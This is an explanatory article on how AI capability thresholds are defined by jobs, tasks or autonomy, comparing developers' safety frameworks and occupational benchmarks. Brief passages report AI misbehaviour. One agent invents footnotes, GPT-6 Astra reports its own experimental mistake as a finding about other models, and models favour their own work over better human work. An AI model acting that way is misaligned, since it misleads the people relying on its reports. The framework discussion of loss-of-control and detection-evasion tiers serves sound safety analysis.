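# Measuring AI capability by human jobs, by tasks or by autonomy: how to choose and judge safety thresholds

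## Three ways to say how capable an AI system is

A capability scale is an ordered set of levels that describe how capable an AI system is. Developers, outside evaluators and lawmakers use such scales, and they often tie safety measures to particular levels, so that when a system reaches one, its developer must test it more, guard it better or stop. The levels have to be defined by something outside the scale. This may be a human job (whether the system could replace a junior researcher, for example), a set of tasks (with the time each would take a person) or autonomy (how much the system does without a person).

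OpenAI used all three measures in September 2026, when it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The name refers to a job. The definition covers tasks, saying that the system "can carry out well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also covers autonomy, saying that the system works "under human direction". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set the goal in a livestream in October 2025, with "a legitimate AI researcher" to follow by March 2028, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), an Engadget story that Ammon News reprinted.

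The three descriptions give rather different impressions of the same system. "Intern" may suggest a person who takes an assignment away and comes back with it done, but OpenAI's own data show more human involvement than that. The company used an automated classifier to judge how its coding agents had done on tasks that researchers gave them, excluding cases with an uncertain outcome. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The definition refers to longer tasks, of a few days, and OpenAI says that more complex tasks need more steering. This is still consistent with the definition, because "under human direction" sets no limit on the amount of direction. The word "agent" is also imprecise. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard meaning for it, and they quote OpenAI's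 own definition as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf".

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents in October completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The mix of tasks changed between those months, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely by kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users, although the label "intern" covers both kinds of work.

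### The basic terms

A scale's anchor is the thing outside the scale that gives it meaning. The anchor for "intern" is a job, and the anchor for "tasks that take a few days" is a set of tasks and the time a person needs to do them.

A threshold is a point on a scale at which a developer's policy or a law requires something to change. A role threshold might be "can do the work of an entry-level researcher", a task threshold "solves 80% of these hacking problems", and an autonomy threshold "runs a week-long project with nobody checking". A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards, reports or pauses. In a later edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft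 and Meta.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same work as an AI system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan developed at Google DeepMind for measuring how close AI has come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. To collect human baselines, researchers would test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, giving them the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the system.

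A system's percentile can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. Suppose that one adult in ten can program, and that a system programs better than half of those who can. It is at the 50th percentile among programmers but the 95th among all adults, because it beats the nine tenths who cannot program and half of the remaining tenth. If a threshold refers to "human level" without specifying which humans, its author or the company it applies to has a lot of room to decide whether a system has reached it.

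Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a system's best performance. A model that fails a task with a bare prompt may pass it with search tools, more attempts and better instructions. Burnell and colleagues accept that the ability people credit to a model will depend on the software around it, and compare this to judging a person more intelligent because they have a calculator. For safety, the main concern is that too little elicitation can make a dangerous system look harmless. This is why evaluations under the early safety frameworks, as METR's 2024 comparison describes them, are meant to draw out a model's full capabilities.

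Uplift is how much better or faster people do something with AI help than without it. If one group of novices needs ten hours for a laboratory procedure and a similar group with an AI assistant needs five, the assistant has doubled their speed. Measuring uplift requires a group without AI help, or another good estimate of what people would have done unaided. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown considerably since 2025, so the record does not measure how much AI agents contributed.

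Permission is what a system is allowed to do in deployment, as distinct from what it is able to do. The Rundown AI relays an example from Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The repair is evidence of Claude's ability, while asking before deployment reflects its permissions, which a company can change in an afternoon without further training.

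### Levels of AGI

The best-known attempt to combine several anchors in one scale is Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It reviews nine existing definitions of AGI, from the Turing Test to OpenAI's charter, and replaces a single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or how many tasks it does that well. The paper appeared at a machine learning conference in 2024, and a later revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

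| Level | Performance required | Narrow example given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a writing checker |
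| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, a Go-playing program |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English, so the standard is stricter than one based on Burnell and colleagues' general sample.

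A narrow system has a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and reaches a level by meeting that level's standard on most of them. A "Competent AGI" would therefore match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and might be Expert or Superhuman on a few. "Levels of AGI" rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 at Level 1 (Emerging) as general systems. It rated them Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. Those ratings are now out of date, but anyone writing a threshold still has to account for systems that have a low general level and perform much better on some tasks.

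The percentiles compare a system with people, and so indirectly with jobs. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to their Exceptional level. They assess generality using a set of tasks. Autonomy has a separate scale. Greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine how much autonomy people should grant a system.

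The paper grades what a system can do and ignores how it does it. Its argument starts from the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In practice, the paper says, the test has often shown how easy people are to fool. Whether a machine thinks is an interesting question, but what it can do is easier to measure and matters more for its effects on the world. A definition that required consciousness would be unusable, since scientists do not agree on how to detect it, and one that required brain-like workings would exclude successful systems that do not learn as humans do. For safety purposes this seems right, because a system that can find a way into a hospital's network is dangerous whether or not it understands anything. But the approach leaves out what a system tends to do. Burnell and colleagues, who also grade only what a system can do, say that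 willingness to take risks and alignment with human values need separate measures.

For a similar reason, the levels describe potential rather than deployment. If AGI meant the actual replacement of workers, a system kept out of use by law or caution would not count, however capable it was. The paper rates DALL-E 2, an image generator of the time, as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work. Skilled users were selling such prompts. A developer that tested the system with ordinary users would have reported the lower level.

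The grid's weakness is that it doesn't specify how to determine a system's general level. Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark, and they leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass, saying only that the share will probably be very high but below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on adjudicating claims about AGI, argues that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs more specification and that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks. The grid also has only two categories of generality, narrow and general, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes a graded series. These gaps do little harm when the grid is used as a vocabulary for discussion, but they would be serious in a rule, because two honest assessors could pick different tasks and give the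 same system ratings a level apart.

Other scales also measure AI against human abilities. For example, the OECD's AI Capability Indicators cover nine domains, such as language and vision, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard.

### What a threshold is for

People write thresholds to warn that a danger is near and to bind someone, usually the developer, to act when it arrives. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) describes how the first safety frameworks did both. They committed companies to assess whether their models were approaching certain capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons or automating AI research. They also prescribed safeguards for when that happened, including better security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

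Levels of AGI pairs its levels with risks, placing mass job displacement around Expert and the most extreme dangers at Exceptional and above, but it doesn't require anyone to act when a system moves up a level. It points instead to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which appeared at about the same time and attached containment measures to its own levels.

A warning threshold has to come early, and it can be vague and sometimes wrong, because a false alarm only leads to some extra testing. A binding threshold has to be worded precisely and state who acts and how, because it may halt a product or a training run, and the people it binds will dispute any loose wording. One solution is to write two thresholds. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, starts with cheap preliminary evaluations and separates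 its pre-hazard thresholds from the hazardous ones.

OpenAI's September post contains an example of each purpose. The research intern goal shows how far the automation of AI research has gone. Outsiders have reason to want that information because many safety experts fear that AI systems improving their own successors could advance faster than humans can control them, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI admits it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to self-improvement of this kind, but it tied no safeguard to reaching the intern goal.

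Under its Preparedness Framework, by contrast, OpenAI confined work on a model called Astra to higher-security research environments on August 7 because of preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analyzed. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

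## Wording a threshold as a human job

People were measuring AI against jobs before any developer had a safety framework. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) as a replacement for the Turing Test. To pass it, programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress toward human-level AI. Nilsson argued for general systems that people could train for new work, much as they train an employee, rather than a separate program for each job.

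A role threshold uses the same comparison but names only one job or a few, because it marks a particular danger. It has to specify the job, its seniority, the number of workers, whether AI must replace those workers or only help them, and at what cost. It also has to specify how to treat the AI tools that people already use. Any of these choices can determine whether a given system has crossed the threshold.

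### Replacing a weapons specialist

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 contains an unusually detailed role threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. An AI system crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic restates this as a test of whether a well-resourced team could use the model to take a weapon from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

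Footnotes explain the terms. The weapons are those that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programs. "Otherwise" refers, for example, to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The "small number" of specialists might be hundreds. Three of these four footnotes give examples rather than definitions, so an assessor could defend a smaller budget or a later date without breaking the policy.

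The threshold depends on who uses the AI as well as on which specialist it would replace. A model could give novices everything the specialist knows and still fall short, because they might lack the practical skill to apply it. A team that already included such a specialist would not need a substitute. The number of specialists matters too. If tens of thousands of people had the expertise, a team with millions of dollars could probably hire one, so an AI substitute would remove much less of the barrier.

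The threshold in the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised the wording in May "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision requires the AI to do more, substituting rather than helping, but sets a lower minimum for the damage the weapon could cause.

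The difference between help and substitution soon mattered for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, although it thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Under the April wording, significant uplift would have met most of the threshold's requirements, but Anthropic would still have had to decide whether the resulting weapons could be far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic again found that a later model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of replacing rare experts, and held that view "with some uncertainty".

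### Seniority and the number of workers

Seniority is a rough measure of how much a worker can do without instruction. According to Fortune, OpenAI's planned "automated AI researcher" would, unlike its "research intern", set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. A threshold set at a junior level comes earlier and leaves more time to prepare. But junior jobs are hard to define, because interns do different work at different companies and employers hire them partly for their potential. An AI system might do all of an intern's current work without ever developing into a researcher.

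The threshold also needs to define which work the job includes. Anthropic (2024) based one threshold on a "remote-only" entry-level researcher, so that a system would not fall short merely because it could not do physical work.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares a model with a team instead of an individual. A model reaches its first level for automating AI research if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities. A team divides up problems, checks its members' work and combines their results, so a system that matches each member on individual assignments may still not match the team.

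"Any team" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that the system could automate every team, but a reader could also take it to mean at least one. If Google had 50 such teams and a system could automate 30, the system would have crossed the threshold on the looser reading but not on the stricter one. Writing "every team" or "at least one team" would remove the ambiguity. On the stricter reading, the system must be able to automate even the hardest team, much as it must be able to do even the hardest job under Anthropic's current research threshold, which covers the company's entire research staff.

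### Help, replacement and cost

A system can help a great deal without being able to replace anyone. If it halves the time every member of a team needs for each task, the team can do twice as much, but the system may still be unable to do any member's job alone. A system will therefore usually reach a threshold for assistance before it reaches one for replacement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, called High, when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The model does not have to do an engineer's whole job, as long as its total effect is large enough. This effect is hard to know, because OpenAI would have to estimate what its researchers would achieve if each had a good engineer as an assistant, and then compare that with what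 they achieve with AI. More staff would not necessarily raise output in proportion. Anthropic similarly notes in its own policy that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Replacement thresholds often include a cost limit, since a company is unlikely to widely use a system that costs a hundred times as much as the people it replaces. Google DeepMind requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", while Anthropic's research-staff threshold allows the AI to cost up to five times as much. If a team costs $5 million a year and a system can do all of its work for $20 million, the system meets Anthropic's cost condition, which allows up to $25 million, but not Google DeepMind's on any ordinary reading of "comparable".

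A cost condition keeps a threshold from covering demonstrations that nobody could afford to repeat. It also means that a system can cross the threshold when computing gets cheaper, even though its abilities have not changed, so a company that uses one has to check old models again as prices fall. A cost condition is less necessary for a weapons threshold, because a single success could be catastrophic and the team's budget already limits its spending.

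### People with which tools?

A threshold that compares AI with people must specify which tools those people have. Researchers now use AI every day, so a comparison with "a researcher" in 2026 is partly a comparison with earlier AI. Most of the wordings above therefore fix a date. Anthropic's weapons threshold suggests 2023 AI models as the baseline. OpenAI uses its researchers' 2024 baseline for self-improvement, and the tools available in 2021 for help to novices with biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind defines its misuse levels relative to a world without generative AI.

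A moving baseline can hide a large change. Suppose a team needs 100 days of a specialist's time with the tools of 2023, and each year's new models cut the remaining need by 30%. The team needs 70 days after one year, 49 after two and about 34 after three. If the threshold is cutting the specialist's time in half, the second year's models reach it when compared with the tools of 2023, but no model ever reaches it when compared with the previous year's tools.

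A fixed date becomes harder to use as a baseline over time, because fewer and fewer people work as they did then. Experimenters can take AI tools away from a control group, but its members may have learned their trade with those tools and do worse without them than people did in 2023. The AI would then look more useful than it is. With OpenAI's 2024 baseline, an assessor also has to separate the model's contribution from changes in the company's staff and computing power.

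The other objection is that a fixed baseline counts dangers that a developer's new model may not have added. If a rival has already released an equally capable system, attackers gain little from another. Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI when it decides whether the model has reached a level, but it considers other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This seems better because readers can still see that the model has become dangerous, even if the developer argues that releasing it adds little risk.

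### OpenAI and Google DeepMind clause by clause

OpenAI's higher self-improvement threshold, Critical, applies to a model capable of "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators is enough to reach it. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and the lagging one is a measured speed-up in progress. The table compares the wording of the roles.

| Clause | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | Google DeepMind, automation level 1 |
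|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Research engineer | Research scientist | Researchers improving AI capabilities |
| Seniority | Mid-career and highly capable | Superhuman | That of the team |
| Number | One assistant for each OpenAI researcher | One agent | Any team at Google |
| Help or replacement | Help | Replacement | Replacement |
| Cost | No condition | No condition | Approximately comparable |
| Baseline date | 2024 | None | None |
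| Main consequence | Stronger security | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A safety case before external or high-risk internal deployment, with very strong security recommended |

The same system could get different results from the two companies. A system that matched every research team at Google, at the same cost, but did not surpass the best human scientists would cross Google DeepMind's threshold. An equivalent system at OpenAI would fit the general description, "fully automated AI R&D", but not the leading indicator that defines it, which requires superhuman ability. OpenAI would have to choose which to apply, and classifying the system as Critical would halt development.

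A system that took over nearly all the programming but chose none of the research directions would probably reach OpenAI's High threshold. It would reach neither of the replacement thresholds. High therefore gives the earliest warning of the three but triggers the mildest response.

Both companies also have thresholds based on effects, alongside those worded as human roles. OpenAI's lagging indicator is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies when a model "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates. An effect threshold avoids arguments about what a job consists of, but nobody can measure the acceleration until it has happened.

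OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, applies the company's role wording and reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement, although OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Two months later, the company announced its research intern. The two claims are consistent because an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, but they show how much the result depends on the job title a threshold names. By mid-August, according to figures that Fortune quotes, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. On a simple headcount, this would be about three assistants for each researcher, but High depends on the impact of the assistance, not its quantity.

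### Why a job is more than its list of tasks

Replacement thresholds are hard to reach because a job can need a person even when AI does most of it. Suppose a job consists of ten necessary tasks, each taking four hours of a 40-hour week, and AI learns to do nine of them. The job is 90% automated by both number of tasks and hours, but it still fails without a person to do the tenth task. AI has reached a threshold of "can do 90% of the tasks" but not one of "can replace the worker".

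The remaining person now has 36 free hours. If the employer has ten such jobs, one worker could do the tenth task for all of them, and the other nine could leave. Or all ten could stay and produce up to ten times as much, if the AI did its share in almost no time and there was enough work to do. The second possibility is the troubling one for AI research, because research could move several times faster without the AI crossing a full-replacement threshold.

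A team building a weapon may be able to do nine of the ten steps itself and lack only someone who can do the tenth. AI that does the tenth step removes that barrier, while automating the nine easier ones only saves the team some time. Anthropic's specialist wording targets this missing step, which a count of automated tasks would weight the same as any other.

Even a system that can do all ten tasks may not be able to do the job. If it succeeds at each task 95% of the time, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, it completes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Human workers also make mistakes, but they often notice and fix them. Job descriptions leave out much of this noticing, as well as deciding what to do next, dropping a task that has become pointless and asking the right colleague for help.

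AI experts have given very different forecasts for tasks and for jobs. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do this for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116, 69 years later.

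This is odd, because an occupation appears to consist of tasks, and a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every job. Respondents may have thought that jobs involve something more, or they may have just reacted to the wording. The survey did not determine which. A similar survey in 2022 also found a gap, with medians of 2060 and 2164. The dates themselves are now outdated, because respondents gave them before coding agents could do hours of work alone. But anyone writing a threshold should still expect careful assessors to reach different answers for "can do everything a research engineer does" and "can replace a research engineer".

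### The case for and against role thresholds

The main advantage of a role threshold is that people outside the field can understand it. A legislator who has never seen an AI benchmark has some idea of what a mid-career engineer does, and can ask sensible questions about a claim that AI does the same job. The wording also stays useful for longer than most tests. A developer may have to replace a set of programming problems once its models solve them all, but comparing the models to an engineer remains useful.

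Wording a threshold as a job can also identify the cause of a danger. If few people know how to make a novel weapon, and other groups fail because they cannot recruit one of them, then an AI's ability to replace that person is very close to what a safety framework needs to detect. A test score needs a further argument to connect it to the danger. The job wording helps most when one kind of worker is truly scarce and is the bottleneck. It helps less for AI research, where progress depends on many kinds of staff and on computing power.

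However, jobs change, partly because of AI. Once AI writes most of the code, a research engineer may spend the week choosing experiments and checking results. A threshold that refers to "a research engineer" without a date becomes harder to cross as AI advances, because each advance removes some work from the job and leaves the part that AI does worst. A system could fully match a research engineer from 2024 but never match a current one.

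AI skill is also uneven, as the success rates of OpenAI's own agents show. An employer can usually assume that someone who can do the difficult parts of a job can also do the easy ones, but this is often false of AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, partly allows for this. One of its tiers for loss of control combines an ability to evade detection with an impact "broadly equivalent to an expert human", though the model "may still have relative strengths and weaknesses". This is more realistic than requiring a match in everything, but the assessor must decide how many weaknesses a system can have and still count as equivalent.

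The most serious objection is that a company can be certain it can do without a research team only once it has tried. Until then, it has to rely on partial evidence, such as staff opinions or tests like GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which give AI samples of professional work. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out its entry-level researcher threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". For weapons, nobody can responsibly run the full trial. AI developers are better placed to judge the automation of their own research. Google DeepMind plans to do so using information about its own progress, reasoning that other groups are unlikely to put much more effort into the work than it does. Even so, the company would be observing the change while it was already under way.

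*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold would trigger a halt too late. Its leading indicator applies only when a model can already do AI research better than the best humans, which is the situation the essay says the halt is meant to prevent. The objection is sound with respect to the halt, because OpenAI's earlier threshold, High, requires stronger security but does not slow development. The essay proposes halting when an AI system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body. An evaluator could test for that before any researcher became replaceable, but someone would have to choose the tasks and establish how long people take to do them.

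## Testing a system against paid human work

A company can learn a good deal about whether AI could do a job by giving an AI system samples of the work and asking people in the trade to judge the results. Occupational benchmarks do this on a larger scale. Their makers choose a set of occupations, collect assignments that professionals have done, along with the finished work, and give AI systems the same assignments. Judges then compare the AI's work with the professional's, ideally without knowing which is which. Results are usually reported as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judges prefer the AI's work. Many published win rates also count ties.

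Each of these steps involves choices that affect the score. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 39% on one test of professional work and 1.7% on another.

### Blind comparison with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the best known of these benchmarks. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector, it chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. To identify digital occupations, it had a language model classify the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on important and frequent ones. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

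Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. An average of five reviewers checked each task. An expert needs about seven hours for the average task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

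For the published tasks, experts from the same occupation ranked unlabeled pieces of work, and each comparison took them over an hour. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The grading was not perfectly blind because the models had recognizable habits, such as Grok occasionally referring to itself by name. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so a verdict on any single task is uncertain, but an average over nearly 2,000 comparisons is much steadier.

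Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A single preference score combines these qualities, which is a drawback for a safety threshold because a system can be dangerous without producing attractive work. The score also depends partly on elicitation. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers told it to check its files carefully before submitting them.

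Models soon caught up with the professionals. In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *How close is AI to taking my job?* that GPT-5.2 had matched them and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably surpassed them. Patwardhan and colleagues had planned for this. They could keep the test useful by replacing the human work with output from increasingly strong models. The scores would still show which model was better, but they would no longer compare models with human professionals.

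The choice of occupations is also disputed. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that areas of work should not be selected by their share of GDP or from O*NET, because AI affects some areas far more than others. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement. Their reason is commercial, as they think many ordinary tasks do not justify the price of the best models. But their selection is also closer to what a safety framework needs, because total pay is a poor guide to danger. A few hundred weapons specialists, for example, would account for very little of it.

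### Acceptance by a client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around a freelance client's decision to accept a whole project or send it back. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, hired freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, then added a few dozen projects from other sources. After several rounds of checking, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The original work had taken an average of 28.9 hours per project and was worth about $144,000 in total. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

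Three evaluators see the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's work and the AI's work. They vote on whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and "would be accepted by a reasonable client". Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which work is the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

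The wording of the three grades leaves out work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but still acceptable. The lowest grade is for work that a reasonable client would reject, and the middle one requires the AI to satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer did. This gap hardly mattered at first, because most failures were obvious. Agents handed in corrupted files, childlike drawings and, in one case, an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The gap matters more as systems improve and more of their work falls near the boundary between these two grades.

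The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. A pass rate near zero can hide progress, so evaluators also compared pairs of AI results and judged which came closer to completing the project. Newer models generally ranked higher. A warning threshold could use these comparisons well before systems begin to pass.

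Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The actual evaluators spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each evaluation, which is long enough to notice a missing file but perhaps too short to find a subtle mistake in an engineering design. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

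Over the next 13 months, the best automation rate rose from one project in forty to about two in five. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These models ran with stronger agent software than the earlier ones, which may account for part of the gain. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

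### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, gave AI agents three of his tasks: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing a newsletter article from supplied data, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. They failed all three. Ho gave two rounds of feedback on the newsletter article, about 40 comments, and still concluded that rewriting it from scratch would be easier. Moving the finished article takes a person two hours of tedious copying. One agent managed the main text but made up the footnotes.

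A larger test followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Six models received roughly the context a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account of their own. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged the models' work by the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The paper treats this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back work of that quality from a person. The criteria the models met may also be the easy ones, so 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it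 was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Such a report could meet many criteria for structure and presentation and still be worse than no report.

Newer models did not change the overall result. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of other benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason for developers to be cautious about using AI as the judge.

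When two Claude models analyzed a data center, their work reached the level that Epoch expects of a contractor but not the level expected of another kind of worker.

The finding that no model passed any task may understate what AI can do, because Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task from the October test. Fable 5.1 usually did that task acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop each task that AI masters, models will keep failing the remaining tasks, however much of the original job they have taken over. Anyone who ties a threshold to such a test should count the retired tasks as passed.

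### Why the same model gets different scores

The tests differ in the work they use as well as in how they grade it.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Separate tasks from 44 occupations | Whole freelance projects | 11 tasks from one employer |
| Instructions | Full instructions in one prompt | A client's brief and files | What a new employee would get |
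| Standard | As good as a professional's work, or better | As good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | Everything expected of an employee |
| GPT-5, 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | No published score | 41.3% | No task passed |

GPT-5 scored far lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval mainly because the Index's projects were harder for AI. Grading is unlikely to explain the gap, since GDPval's data suggest that clients would be easier to please than its judges. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. These experts rated only about 29% of the losing work as bad or catastrophic. They called nearly half of it "acceptable but subpar" and thought the rest was better than the professional's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of its output was bad or catastrophic (0.61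 × 0.29), and the other 82% was usable. Counting usable work instead of wins would therefore have roughly doubled its GDPval score.

One reason is that freelance projects include a great deal of video, 3D modeling and design, and agents in 2025 were poor at looking at their own results to check them. GDPval has more of the writing, research and office documents that they did well. Another reason is that the average freelance project took a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task, and GPT-5 and the other models won less often on GDPval's longer tasks. Evaluators can also build a scale from task length alone, by measuring how long a task a system can complete.

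Differences in the instructions account for some of the gap between the GDPval results and Epoch's. GDPval prompts specify where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. GPT-5 did worse when the prompts were cut to 42% of their original length, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Whoever writes full instructions has already done part of the job, and the models in Epoch's test had to do more of that part themselves.

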